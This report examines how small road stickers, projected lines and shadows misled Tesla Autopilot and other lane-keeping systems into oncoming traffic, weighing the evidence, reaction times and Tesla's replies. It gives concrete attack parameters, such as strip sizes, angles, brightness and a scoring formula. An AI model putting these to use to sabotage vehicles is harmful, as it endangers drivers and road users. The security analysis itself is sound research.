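1. Before the intersection, the car has the centre line on its left and its own right-hand line on its right.
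2. Both lines end at the intersection, and the stickers lie ahead. The software treats them as the continuation of the right-hand line. As Futurism described the layout, the stickers led off to the left while the road went straight on.
3. The car keeps the stickers on its right, as it would a real right-hand line, and so turns left. It ignores the centre line on the far side, which would have shown where its own lane continued.
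4. By the middle of the intersection, the far-side centre line is on the car's right. The software now takes this line, which is real, as the right-hand line.
5. The car stays to the left of the centre line, and this puts it in the oncoming lane.

The exchange of lines in the fourth step needs only a slight turn. Suppose the lane is 3.6 metres wide, so the car starts 1.8 metres to the right of the road's centre. It then drifts 1 metre to the left, which leaves 0.8 metres, and the far-side centre line begins 10 metres ahead. The start of that line appears to the right of the camera's central axis once the car has turned left by more than:

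$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{0.8}{10}\right) \approx 4.6^\circ$$

The lab gave no distances, so these are only an illustration. It also didn't explain how the software sorted lines into left and right, but the software could plausibly take a line to the right of where the car is heading as the right-hand line.

After the exchange of lines, the car no longer depended on the stickers, because a real line kept it in the wrong lane. This may explain how such a short row of stickers had such a large effect. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) puts the row's length at under 5 metres, although Keen's white paper contains no measurement of it. Jing and colleagues later recorded the same exchange in their own road test.

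The stickers still had to mislead the software for more than an instant. Sato and colleagues calculated that with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that limits how quickly the steering can turn, a single misread camera frame could move a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. Tesla's limits may have been different, but a car must misread many frames in a row to shift across much of a lane.

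Lane-centering software generally steers for the midpoint between the left and right lines, according to Sato and colleagues, but the lab did not state what the Tesla used as its left line while the stickers were on its right. The software might have assumed a standard lane width, relied on its record of recent lanes, or detected some other mark.

### Did the car really drive into the oncoming lane?

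The white paper says what the car "would" do in most of these steps, and introduces the stickers by saying what the lab hoped they would achieve. That wording could equally describe a plan or a result. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), a paper on altered road signs, describes the fake lane as "not demonstrated yet in real driving conditions".

The lab's other statements indicate that the drive took place. In its abstract, the lab lists misleading the car into the oncoming lane among the things it proved, and one photo caption describes the view from inside the car during testing. In its Chinese announcement, the lab wrote that road markings could make the car misjudge the lane lines as it drove past and enter the oncoming lane.

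Together, these statements make it likely that the car completed the manoeuvre at least once. The criticism is fairer if "real driving conditions" means ordinary traffic, because the lab did not report a test among other cars.

### What the lab left out

The lab's account of the road test takes up about a page, including a diagram and a photograph. It leaves out most of what another team would need to repeat the test or to judge how reliably the stickers worked:

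- **The stickers.** The lab gave neither their number nor their size and spacing. It specified three squares for the image test, and some news reports gave the same number for the road.
- **The speed.** A car crosses a 20-metre intersection in 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h, but takes 7.2 seconds at 10 km/h. The speed therefore affects how many frames the software has to misread and how long a driver has to react.
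- **The number of runs and failures.** The lab did not state whether the car entered the oncoming lane every time, or how often the researchers had to move the stickers before it did.
- **A control run.** The lab did not report driving the car through the same intersection without stickers.
- **The end of the drive.** The lab did not report how far the car travelled in the oncoming lane, whether it gave a warning, or when the driver took over.

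The stickers were white in the lab's video, according to Schrader (2019) in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. The red dashes in the white paper's diagram only mark where the stickers lay. In describing the video, Schrader doesn't give the car's speed or the number of runs, or mention a drive without stickers.

The missing number of runs matters because a single success is consistent with very different success rates. If the lab made one run and it worked, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100%. If the lab made 20 runs and reported the only one that worked, the rate was probably low.

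The obvious way to find stickers that work is to put some down, drive over them and move them if nothing happens. Jing and colleagues called this "very labor-intensive and error-prone". The lab may have worked this way in 2019, and an attacker could do the same. The lab called the attack "simple to deploy", but whether that is true depends partly on how many attempts it took. The lab also said the materials are easy to obtain, which is true however many attempts it took, because anyone can buy stickers.

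### An intersection without lane lines

The stickers were probably more effective because the lab tested them on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues objected to this because manufacturers don't design lane centering for such conditions. They also measured how well a false line works when real ones are present.

For that test, they used OpenPilot and recordings of real drives on roads with lane lines. They added a white line 10 centimetres wide to the recorded images, tried every combination of start and end points on a grid, and kept the most successful line. They counted a run as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they gave as a driver's average reaction time.

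The best line up to 12 metres long succeeded in only 2.5% of cases. At 36 metres, the rate rose to 53.75%. The researchers' own attack, a road patch with a computer-optimised pattern of dirt, succeeded in 66.25% of cases at 12 metres and 100% at 36.

These results come from different software, so they do not show how a Tesla would have behaved on a road with lane lines. They suggest that a few short marks have much less influence when the software also detects real lines. At the lab's intersection, the stickers were the only lane markings in view until the far-side lines appeared.

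The lack of lane lines also makes the missing control run, a drive without the stickers, a serious gap. On a straight road with clear lines, it is reasonable to assume the car would have stayed in its lane. In the middle of an intersection, Autosteer might have continued straight, picked up the lines on the far side, returned control to the driver or wandered. If the car sometimes drifted left there without the stickers, the lab could have blamed them for a mistake the car was already making.

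The image test is the best evidence that the stickers caused the turn, because it showed that the network detected similar marks as a lane line. The car also turned the way the stickers led, which matches the lab's explanation, but one matching route is weaker evidence than a comparison between runs.

Sato and colleagues made such a comparison with a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove past ten times with their attack and ten times without. For the attack, they fed a false lane result directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the others. If the attack had made no difference, the chance of all ten collisions falling in the attack runs would have been 1 in 184,756, so the experiment clearly linked the false lane result to the collisions. It did not test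 whether the camera would misread a real patch.

The lab could have learned a lot from far fewer runs. If the car had entered the oncoming lane in all three runs with the stickers and in none of three runs without them, the chance of that split by luck alone would have been 1 in 20. The researchers could also have laid the same stickers to lead right. If the car had then turned right, it would have been hard to argue that it was merely wandering.

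### Two separate faults

Two things had to go wrong for the car to enter the oncoming lane. The lane detector had to detect the stickers as a lane line, and the controller had to steer along a path towards oncoming traffic.

If the lab's explanation is right, the neural network detected the fake line, and neither the code that discards false detections nor the strict checks on the car's map rejected it. Jing and colleagues suggested having the software reject lines that are much smaller than real ones or that don't fit the real lines around them, for instance because following them would require a sharp turn. They also suggested adding pictures of fake markings to the training data.

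In the second half of the intersection, the software detected a real line that belonged on the car's left but treated it as the line on its right. Better detection would not have corrected this mistake. Old paint or a stray construction marking could have turned the car far enough to cause the same error without an attacker.

The lab proposed changing the controller. It argued that a car needs to recognise oncoming lanes to drive itself on roads open to other traffic. If the car detected that the fake line led into an oncoming lane, it could ignore the line and avoid an accident.

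The lab did not explain how the car would detect that it was in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues suggested using GPS and radar for this, and taking account of approaching vehicles. They also wanted the car to warn the driver about any abnormal line and hand back control.

The Tesla's software kept a history of recent lanes, so as a simple check it could in principle have extended the centre line across the intersection. This would have predicted where the line should reappear, to the left of the car. The lab did not analyse the controller, so it is unknown whether the stored history was accurate enough for this.

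Even a car that recognised oncoming lanes could follow a fake line into a kerb. And a car that always refused to cross the centre line would make a mistake at roadworks, where temporary markings sometimes direct traffic across it.

### Were the stickers an adversarial example?

In its abstract, the lab says it used an "improved optimization algorithm" to generate adversarial examples for the wipers and for lane recognition. The security writer Bruce Schneier also used the term "adversarial" in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. But the lab described no computer search for the fake-lane test, and the researchers appear to have chosen those marks by hand.

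Sato and colleagues noted that the lab had not generated its stickers systematically. Sato and Chen classed the test as a "drawing-lane-line attack", separate from attacks that use optimised road patches. They considered a drawn line effective because lane detection is designed to find lines on the road. In their experience, a drawn line worked less well than an optimised patch, but they judged the weakness more severe because the attack is so easy to carry out.

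The lack of a search doesn't settle the question, because someone could find an adversarial example by hand. It is more useful to ask whether a person and the software would see different things. Two cases of altered road signs show how much the answer can vary:

- Dawn Song, a professor at UC Berkeley, used innocuous-looking stickers to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit, as MIT Technology Review reported. A person would be unlikely to confuse the two.
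- The security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that a Tesla's camera read it as 85. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that the sign would fool a person too, according to MIT Technology Review in *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Mobileye does not regard tricking the camera as an attack.

The lane stickers are somewhere between these cases. A row of white marks resembles a dashed line, and some real intersections have dashed lines to guide traffic across. The driver also sees the marks from nearly the same angle as the camera, so in both views the gaps between marks look smaller farther away.

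The lab described the stickers as unobtrusive, but in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping Assistance System* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues called them "a line of big white dots". The lab did not report asking drivers what they saw, so there is no direct evidence on whether people would have taken the stickers for a lane line.

Even a driver who mistook the stickers for a dashed line, as the car did, would probably not have followed it into the oncoming lane. The driver would have noticed that the road continued straight ahead and that the line led to the wrong side of it.

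On that view, the stickers are more like a forged road marking than the altered panda picture. If people would also see a line, training the network to see as people do would not solve the problem. The car would still need a way to check where the line leads before following it.

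## Has the result been repeated?

The result has been repeated only in part. In 2021, a team that included members of Keen Lab described a similar drive into the oncoming lane and measured which markings worked best, but it used the same car model and software. By then, researchers in Israel had also used projected light to lead a different Tesla towards the oncoming lane. There is no known published repeat of the sticker test on newer Tesla software.

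### The same car model and software

Jing and colleagues tested the same car model, hardware and software that the lab had listed in its 2019 white paper, and they may even have used the same car. Their success makes it less likely that the lab's result was a fluke, but it can't show whether the weakness survived Tesla's later updates. The software was about three years old when their paper appeared in August 2021 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

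The paper is also not an independent replication, because most of its authors belonged to the lab. Another team might have caught a problem that the lab overlooked both times, such as a car that drifts at intersections even without stickers. Peer reviewers can question a method, but they only read the manuscript and don't repeat the test.

The paper is most useful for its measurements. The lab gave no dimensions for any marking in 2019, but Jing and colleagues gave the size, position and brightness of their best digital markings, and the size of the strips they used in most of their road tests.

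### How the researchers scored a marking

The team wanted a marking that the car would detect but a driver would overlook. They described each candidate with eight numbers: length, width, distance ahead of the camera, distance to the side, gap between neighbouring marks, added brightness, angle and number of marks. They gave lengths and distances in centimetres on the ground, so they could copy a marking from the screen to the road with a tape measure.

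They drew each candidate into the camera's picture by brightening the pixels it would cover. Then they read the lane image and calculated a score, the strength of the detected line divided by the visibility of the marking:

$$S = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}}{V_{\text{marking}}} = \frac{\sum_{p} G_p}{N \, \Delta G}$$

The sum in the numerator is over the pixels of the false line in the lane image, so a marking that produces no line scores zero. $G_p$ is the grey value of pixel $p$, which reflects how confident the network was at that point. $N$ is the number of pixels the marking covers in the camera's picture, and $\Delta G$ is the brightness added to each of them, on a scale from 0 to 255.

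If a marking covers 100 pixels and brightens each by 12, its visibility is 1,200. If it produces a false line of 3,000 pixels with an average grey value of 200, the line's strength is 600,000 and the score is 600,000 / 1,200 = 500. A marking that brightened each pixel by 24 but produced the same line would score 250, so the search favours small, faint markings that still produce a strong line.

The score is a rough guide to what a driver would notice. A thin bright line and a broad faint smudge get the same score if their totals match, although people may spot one much sooner than the other. Distant markings also score as less visible because they cover less of the picture, even though the driver will later pass them up close. In the pinhole camera model, doubling the distance to a small patch of flat road cuts the area it covers in the picture to about an eighth.

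A high score doesn't guarantee that the car will turn. A faint marking can score well even if it produces only a moderately strong line, and the researchers did not report how strong a line had to be for Autosteer to follow it.

### The best markings in five scenes

The team ran the search, using particle swarm optimisation, on five pictures from the car's camera. In each case, the original lane image had no line on the side where they wanted to create one. They limited the search to a single strip parallel to the car:

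| Scene | Width | Length | Distance ahead | Added brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean, bright ground | 1 cm | 117 cm | 15.30 m | 12 | 579 |
| 2. Clean, bright ground with distracting objects | 5 cm | 59 cm | 13.37 m | 28 | 177 |
| 3. Clean, dark ground with distracting objects | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12.53 m | 12 | 315 |
| 4. Clean, dim underground garage | 1 cm | 133 cm | 11.68 m | 7 | 563 |
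| 5. Dirty, bright ground with distracting objects | 1 cm | 83 cm | 10.14 m | 25 | 108 |
| Average | 2 cm | 93 cm | 12.60 m | 17 | 348 |

The average strip was about as long as a walking stick, only slightly brighter than the ground, and much narrower than a painted lane line, which is commonly 10 to 15 centimetres wide. These results strongly support the lab's 2019 claim that the network would identify very small marks as a lane line.

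Three of the five strips ended up 1 centimetre wide. If the camera's picture spanned about 50 degrees, a strip that narrow would be roughly one pixel wide at 12.6 metres, so narrowing it further would hardly reduce the number of pixels it touched. One centimetre may also have been the narrowest width the search allowed.

The markings worked less well in the more cluttered scenes. On dirty ground, the best score was less than a fifth of the score in the first scene. Jing and colleagues attributed the extra brightness needed in scenes 2 and 5 to dirty ground, but they had listed the ground in scene 2 as clean. Distracting objects don't fully explain it either, because scene 3 also had them and needed a brightness increase of only 12. Five pictures are too few to separate these causes.

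The team then tried one to five strips in the first scene, at angles from 0 to 30 degrees on each side, for a total of 70 combinations. The number of strips made little consistent difference. On the left, the average score was 439 for one strip, 509 for two and 397 for five.

The angle mattered more. On the left, the average score was 466 for parallel strips (0 degrees) and 539 at 5 degrees, but 268 at 30 degrees. The scores on the right were lower at every angle and fell from 293 at 0 degrees to 177 at 30 degrees.

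An attacker needs to angle the line to steer the car sideways, but the angle can be small. A car that follows a line at 5 degrees for 20 metres moves 1.75 metres sideways, and at 10 degrees it moves 3.5 metres, nearly a full lane. On the left, both angles scored at least as well as no angle.

In these tests, as in the 2019 drive through the intersection, there was no real lane line on the same side as the false one, so the tests don't show how the network would respond to a faint strip laid beside clear paint.

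### White strips on the road

Next, the researchers put stickers on the ground and drove towards them. They used either one strip, 1.5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide, or two strips, each 0.4 metres long and 1 centimetre wide, set 0.7 metres apart. If 0.7 metres is the gap between the two strips, the pair also spanned 1.5 metres but used about half as much material.

The team recorded 60 frames of the lane image as the car went from 15 metres away to 3, or about one frame every 20 centimetres. They measured the strength of the false line in each frame and found the following:

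- **Angle.** Parallel strips produced a clearly stronger line than strips turned by 15 or 30 degrees, with either one strip or two.
- **Distance.** The line from the single strip was strongest between 5 and 12 metres away. The line from the pair was strongest between 5 and 7 metres. At 9 metres and beyond, the single strip worked better.
- **Light.** The single strip worked about equally well in bright and dark surroundings. The pair produced a stronger line in the dark at 7 metres and beyond.

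The distance result is weak evidence against the idea that separate marks are mistaken for a line because the gaps between them look smaller from farther away. If that were the main effect, the pair should have done relatively well at long distances. But the single strip also had more white material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

The strips in the road test were more conspicuous than the best markings on the computer. The researchers could not precisely control the added brightness on a real road, where it depends on the light and the sticker's texture. They chose white stickers, which made the added brightness high. The car's response to them is therefore no evidence that a strip only 17 levels brighter than the ground would work outdoors.

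Jing and colleagues wrote that a person could hardly notice the single strip from the driver's seat, and they printed a photograph of the view. They did not report testing this with drivers. A strip 1 centimetre wide is easy to miss at speed, but the researchers were poorly placed to judge how easy because they had laid it themselves and knew it was there.

The lane image is also incomplete evidence, because a driving system can detect a false line without acting on it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a 2026 paper, cites work on other driving systems in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were also running. The team had to let the Tesla drive to find out whether it would steer by a false line.

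### The crossroads run

The researchers chose a crossroads where the lane lines ended ahead of the car, as at the intersection in the lab's 2019 test. They used their search to design markings, stuck them to the road, switched on Autosteer and let the car cross.

The car swerved left into the oncoming lane and ended up 5.1 metres from its correct path. With lanes 3.6 metres wide, that is well over a full lane. The authors calculated that the shift took 0.918 seconds. The car averaged more than 40 km/h, and nobody touched the controls during the manoeuvre.

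The team recorded the camera's picture and the lane image throughout the drive. Just before the car entered the crossroads, the markings appeared as a line and the car began to swerve. The road's middle line then moved from the car's left to its right in the lane image, as in the lab's 2019 account.

This recording is the main improvement on the 2019 report, which left readers to infer that the false line had caused the turn. In the 2021 run, the car began to turn at almost the same moment that the false line appeared, so it is unlikely that the car was merely wandering.

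A drive without the markings would have been better evidence, but the paper doesn't report one. It describes one run and doesn't give a success rate, the number of attempts, or the size and layout of the markings in that run, although it gives the dimensions of the strips in the earlier road tests.

The layout matters because the earlier results make it hard to see how a single short strip could have been enough. The line from the single strip was strongest over 7 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.63 seconds. Another team would have to guess whether the researchers laid several markings one after another or the car kept following a stored line until it detected the real one on the far side.

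The crossroads run may not have been a new drive. Jing and colleagues do not cite the 2019 white paper, and they call their work "the first investigation" of lane detection in a real vehicle, which would be odd if they regarded the lab's earlier test as separate work. The two accounts match on the car, the software, the kind of road and the order of events, so the paper could be a fuller account of the same experiments.

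Even if the drives were separate, they are too few to reliably estimate how often the stickers work. Two successes in two attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the true rate. Six successes in six attempts would have raised the lower end to 54%. Both calculations assume that the researchers reported every attempt, which neither account states.

Tesla's reply to Keen Lab provides some outside support, because the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour with Autosteer on. Tesla had good reason to dispute the finding if it thought the car would not respond. But its confirmation does not show how often the attack works.

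### Projected lane lines at night

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel came closer to an independent test. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, studied "phantoms", flat images that a driver-assistance system mistakes for real objects. The group displayed the images with projectors and digital screens, so it didn't have to leave anything on the road.

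In one test, the group projected lane lines that veered towards the other side of the road. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot hardware 2.5 deviated towards the oncoming lane in response. This is the same basic failure that the lab reported in 2019, but produced by a different team on a different model of Tesla.

Accounts of Ben-Gurion University's projector test differ. Sato and Chen describe a Model S and a drone. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article that the university reposted, describes a Model X and an assistant who held the projector because local law restricted drones. The second account is more likely to be right, since the researchers' own university reposted it and Threatpost also names a Model X.

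The group used several projectors that cost $200 to $300, one of them rated at only 100 lumens, which is dim for a projector. The test needed darkness, whereas the strips that Jing and colleagues used also worked in daylight. Jing and colleagues also objected that a driver could easily notice the projection.

Ben-Gurion University's Model X probably ran newer software than the lab's Model S. This is an inference, because neither the university nor Threatpost gives a software version. The university's researchers were in contact with Tesla from May to October 2019, after Tesla had replaced the vision system in 2018.6.1, and they found an experimental stop-sign feature in the car's software. If the software was newer, the test is modest evidence that Autopilot would still follow a false line after that change.

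Tesla declined to comment on the findings because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to switch on the stop-sign feature, so the company never confirmed or disputed the lane result. The researchers replied that the change had not influenced the steering towards the oncoming lane, which is plausible, since recognising stop signs and following lane lines are different tasks.

The driver braked and took over when the car headed in an unsafe direction, so the test shows that the car began to follow the projected lines but not how far it would have gone. Neither article reports the number of runs or a drive along the same stretch with the projector off.

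*teslas autopilot driver assist system tricked by ghostly projections* (2020), a news item, states that the Model X temporarily ignored the physical lane lines and followed the projected ones. If that is correct, the projection worked despite competing real lines, a difficulty the lab's stickers never faced. However, the item is a brief secondhand account, too weak to settle whether the road had real lane lines.

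The projection supports the 2019 claim that Autopilot would steer towards oncoming traffic if it detected a line leading there. But because a projector can draw complete, bright lane lines on a dark road, the projection doesn't support the claim that a few small marks are enough to create such a line.

The group later tested a Model X with the newer hardware 3. In their summary of that work, Nassi and colleagues list attacks involving stop signs, other road signs and a projected pedestrian, so these don't extend the lane result to the newer computer. Their tests of another company's system, the Mobileye 630, also involved road signs.

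### Later Tesla software and other makes

A search of research papers up to October 2026 found no test of how later Tesla software, or any other carmaker's built-in lane keeping, responds to deliberately added road markings. The search did not cover news reports or owners' videos, so such a test may exist.

The gap in published tests is weak evidence about whether newer Teslas are safe from stickers, because a team that laid strips in front of a current Tesla and saw it drive straight on would have had a less striking result to publish. Jing and colleagues, the researchers best placed to follow up, named OpenPilot and Apollo, two driving systems whose code is public, as their next targets. They also said they would check whether Tesla adopted any countermeasure, but no such check is known to have been published.

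*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes the closest recent road test. Researchers used a canopy with holes to cast a shadow across the road, leaving stripes of sunlight that resembled lane lines. A car fitted with a Comma 3X, an aftermarket device that runs OpenPilot, left its lane and hit a barrier. The test shows that false lines can still mislead a driver-assistance system on a real road, but not that they can mislead one built by a carmaker.

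The same researchers also tested whether people notice the false markings, which the lab and its 2021 co-authors had judged for themselves. Under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the stripes. That figure doesn't carry over to stickers, because the stripes were patches of sunlight, which drivers see all the time and have little reason to remark on.

They also tried a defence that tracks lines over time instead of processing each picture separately. It prevented 58.5% to 68.0% of the cases in which the software accepted a false line. Tesla's version 9 network processed two frames together, according to Jimmy_d's forum analysis, which might have given it some similar protection. But two frames cover a much shorter period than the defence's tracking, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect on a Tesla.

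There is far more data on how production cars handle ordinary roads. *OpenLKA* (2025) contains data from 389.1 hours of driving with 62 production models, including in bad weather and on roads with worn lane lines. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that faded or low-contrast lines often caused a car to leave its lane or the lane-keeping system to switch off.

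In most of those failures, the car misses a real line, whereas in the sticker test it detected a false one. If a manufacturer responded by making its software more sensitive to faint lines, the software could become easier to fool with false ones. The driving data can't show whether that has happened, because the researchers don't list deliberately added markings among the conditions.

Carmakers may face little outside pressure to run such a test. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that standards set minimum requirements for lane keeping, but that no universally accepted procedure exists for evaluating it more fully.

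Simulations can't replace a repeat of the test, because lane detectors respond too differently to the same attack. Sato and Chen based a drawn-line attack on the 2021 work and ran it on four publicly available lane detectors. One detector's accuracy fell from 87% to 58%, but another's fell only from 72% to 68%. The accuracy of a detector that classifies each pixel, the same general type as Tesla's, fell from 89% to 72%. Tesla trained its own network on its own data, so any of these results could be a poor guide to how that network would respond.

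For *LanEvil*, researchers connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and let it steer a virtual Audi at up to 45 mph through scenes with misleading shadows and reflections. This tested steering as well as lane detection, but it used OpenPilot's steering code, not Tesla's. The result of the sticker test depended on how Tesla's code filtered the false line and chose a path, and that code has never been public.

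## Was Tesla right that this was not a real-world concern?

Tesla had good answers on the steering flaw and the wipers, but a weaker one on the lane stickers. It argued that a driver could override Autopilot at any time, but a rough calculation suggests the car could reach the oncoming lane before a typical driver reacted. Tesla had better reason to doubt that anyone would try this, since there is no known case of stickers misleading a Tesla outside a test.

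### Tesla's replies to the three findings

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply to each finding alongside its own summary.

Tesla replied that its 2017 and 2018 updates had already dealt with the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack. The 2017 update can't have been enough by itself, because the lab broke into a car running 2018 software. But Tesla had closed the flaw by the time the public heard of it.

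On the wipers, Tesla objected that the test used a television placed in front of the windscreen, and said the result was not "a safety or security issue". It also pointed out that the owner's manual described the automatic setting as a beta feature and that drivers could switch to manual. This is a reasonable answer, because wipers running on dry glass are mostly a nuisance and the driver does not have to turn them off quickly.

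In response to the lane test, Tesla wrote that the researchers had changed the car's surroundings, for example by placing tape on the road or altering lane lines. It called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla was claiming both that such tampering is unrealistic and that a driver would correct the result, and these claims need separate answers.

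Tesla addressed the wipers and lanes together in an emailed statement to reporters, quoted in The Register's *FYI* (2019). It said that a driver could override Autopilot and could also operate the wipers by hand. Grouping the two makes a steering error seem easier to correct than it is, because a driver has perhaps a second to deal with a swerve.

Tesla did not dispute that the markings changed the car's behavior, and it did not claim to have changed lane recognition. The Register credited Musk with fixing bugs in its subheading, but said in the article that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws.

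### Praise, but no bounty

Musk praised the lab's "solid work" in a tweet on 1 April 2019. A Tesla spokesperson said in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* that the research had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill" but did not qualify for an award from Tesla's bug bounty program, which paid up to $15,000.

FreightWaves gives no reason for the decision. Tesla had already patched the steering flaw and considered the other two findings unrealistic, so it may have seen nothing left to reward. In any case, a bounty program's rules determine what a company will pay for, so the decision is poor evidence of how dangerous the stickers were.

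Tesla gave a similar answer two years later, when Jing and colleagues sent the company the details of their attack and their demonstration videos. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour with Autosteer on, and emphasised that the driver should still pay full attention. It mentioned no plan to fix the weakness, though it could have changed the software later without telling the researchers.

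### How much time does a driver have?

Jing and colleagues disputed the override argument. They wrote that the car in their crossroads run moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, and they cited a study by Green that put drivers' reaction times to unexpected events at 1.20 to 1.35 seconds. On these figures, the car would have been deep in the oncoming lane before the driver reacted.

The 0.918-second figure can't describe a swerve that begins from straight ahead. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a car covers 10.2 metres in that time. To end up 5.1 metres to the side, it would have to travel at 30 degrees to the road from the first instant:

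$$t = \frac{5.1}{11.11 \times \sin 30^\circ} \approx 0.918 \text{ s}$$

The match to three decimal places suggests that the researchers calculated the time this way rather than measuring it from their video. They do not show the calculation, but 30 degrees was the steepest angle they tried for their markings. The formula leaves out the time the car needs to turn.

Suppose instead that the car starts straight ahead and accelerates sideways at a constant rate $a$. The distance it moves sideways is $y = \frac{1}{2}at^2$, so the required acceleration is:

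$$a = \frac{2 \times 5.1}{0.918^2} \approx 12.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is more than the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², and more than ordinary tyres can normally provide. By the end, the car's sideways speed would also be 11.1 metres per second, its entire speed, so it would be driving straight across the road.

A more realistic estimate needs a lower acceleration, but neither the lab nor Jing and colleagues reported a measured one. This estimate assumes 3 m/s², a little under a third of gravity, which is not a known limit of Tesla's software. At that rate, the car would take about 1.8 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, twice as long as the paper claims and longer than Green's reaction times.

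However, the car doesn't have to move 5.1 metres to be in danger. If it is 2 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, its side is only 0.75 metres from the line. At 3 m/s², it reaches the line in about 0.7 seconds. Other assumed accelerations give the following results:

| Sideways acceleration | Time to reach the line (0.75 m) | Time to move 5.1 m | Distance moved after 1.20 s | Distance moved after 1.35 s |
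|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 3.2 s | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.8 s | 2.2 m | 2.7 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 3.6 m | 4.6 m |

In the gentlest of these swerves, the driver would react at about the time the car reached the line. In the others, the car would already be over the line by the time the driver reacted.

The driver also has to stop the sideways movement. After 1.2 seconds at 3 m/s², the car is moving sideways at 3.6 metres per second. If the driver steers back twice as hard, at 6 m/s², it takes another 0.6 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop the drift. The car ends up about 3.2 metres off course, almost a full lane, before it starts to return. Under these assumptions, an attentive driver would shorten the swerve but not prevent it.

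On an empty road, the driver would probably recover unharmed, but with another car close by, there might not be time. If an oncoming car is also travelling at 40 km/h, the gap between the two cars shrinks by about 27 metres in those first 1.2 seconds.

The calculation could be off in either direction. Steering builds up gradually, which would give the driver more time than constant acceleration does. Green's study was about braking, and a driver already holding the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner. But Sato and colleagues used an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds in their simulations, and in that time a sideways acceleration of only 1.6 m/s² would move the car the full 5.1 metres.

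Jing and colleagues accepted that a driver who knew about the attack and was watching the ground closely could notice the stickers early enough to take over before the swerve began. Few drivers would have a reason to watch the ground that closely.

### Do drivers stay ready to take over?

Tesla said that drivers "should be prepared" to override Autopilot. This protects them only if they actually are prepared, and US regulators have questioned whether Tesla did enough to make sure of that.

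In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla disagreed with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but recalled the cars voluntarily. It sent out an update that made visual alerts more prominent and let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

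The following April, NHTSA began to examine whether that update was adequate. Its preliminary analysis found crashes involving cars that already had the update.

Since 2024, Tesla's main check on the driver has been a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, this monitoring does not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway.

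In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable driver-assistance system, which still requires supervision. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring should work more often when drivers wear hats and sunglasses, but it is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

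Better monitoring should help with drivers who are texting or asleep, because they would take much longer than 1.2 seconds to respond. It can't do much about the first 1.2 seconds, since even an attentive driver needs time to recognise an unexpected swerve and react.

The driver's duty to supervise Autopilot has not always protected Tesla in court. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, in a case with about $243 million at stake. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Digital Trends does not connect the crash with altered road markings.

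### Is a sticker just a booby trap?

Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, defended Tesla's other claim. He told FreightWaves that the lab had deliberately modified a road, which he called "more akin to a booby trap", and had not found a bug, a software problem or a hardware limitation. He added that it would be very hard to set a proper limit for this kind of interference.

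Dans has a point about responsibility. Someone who puts down markings to send cars into oncoming traffic is to blame for what follows, and no manufacturer can protect drivers from every kind of sabotage. A person could also cause a crash by tipping oil onto a bend, moving the cones at roadworks or taking down a stop sign, none of which requires any knowledge of neural networks.

Even so, the test exposed a weakness in the software. Oil on the road can make any car skid, whereas the stickers worked because Autopilot accepted a few small marks as a lane line and followed them to the wrong side of the road. Rejecting lines much smaller than real ones, as Jing and colleagues suggested, would be a reasonable safeguard, though it would not stop somebody who painted a full-size fake line.

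Stickers would also appeal to a saboteur in ways that oil or a missing sign would not. They are cheap, need no access to the car, and may leave other drivers unaffected. The Register warned that such markings could create accident black spots for Teslas, and that crash investigators would struggle to spot them. A saboteur could put them down hours before a crash and be far away by then.

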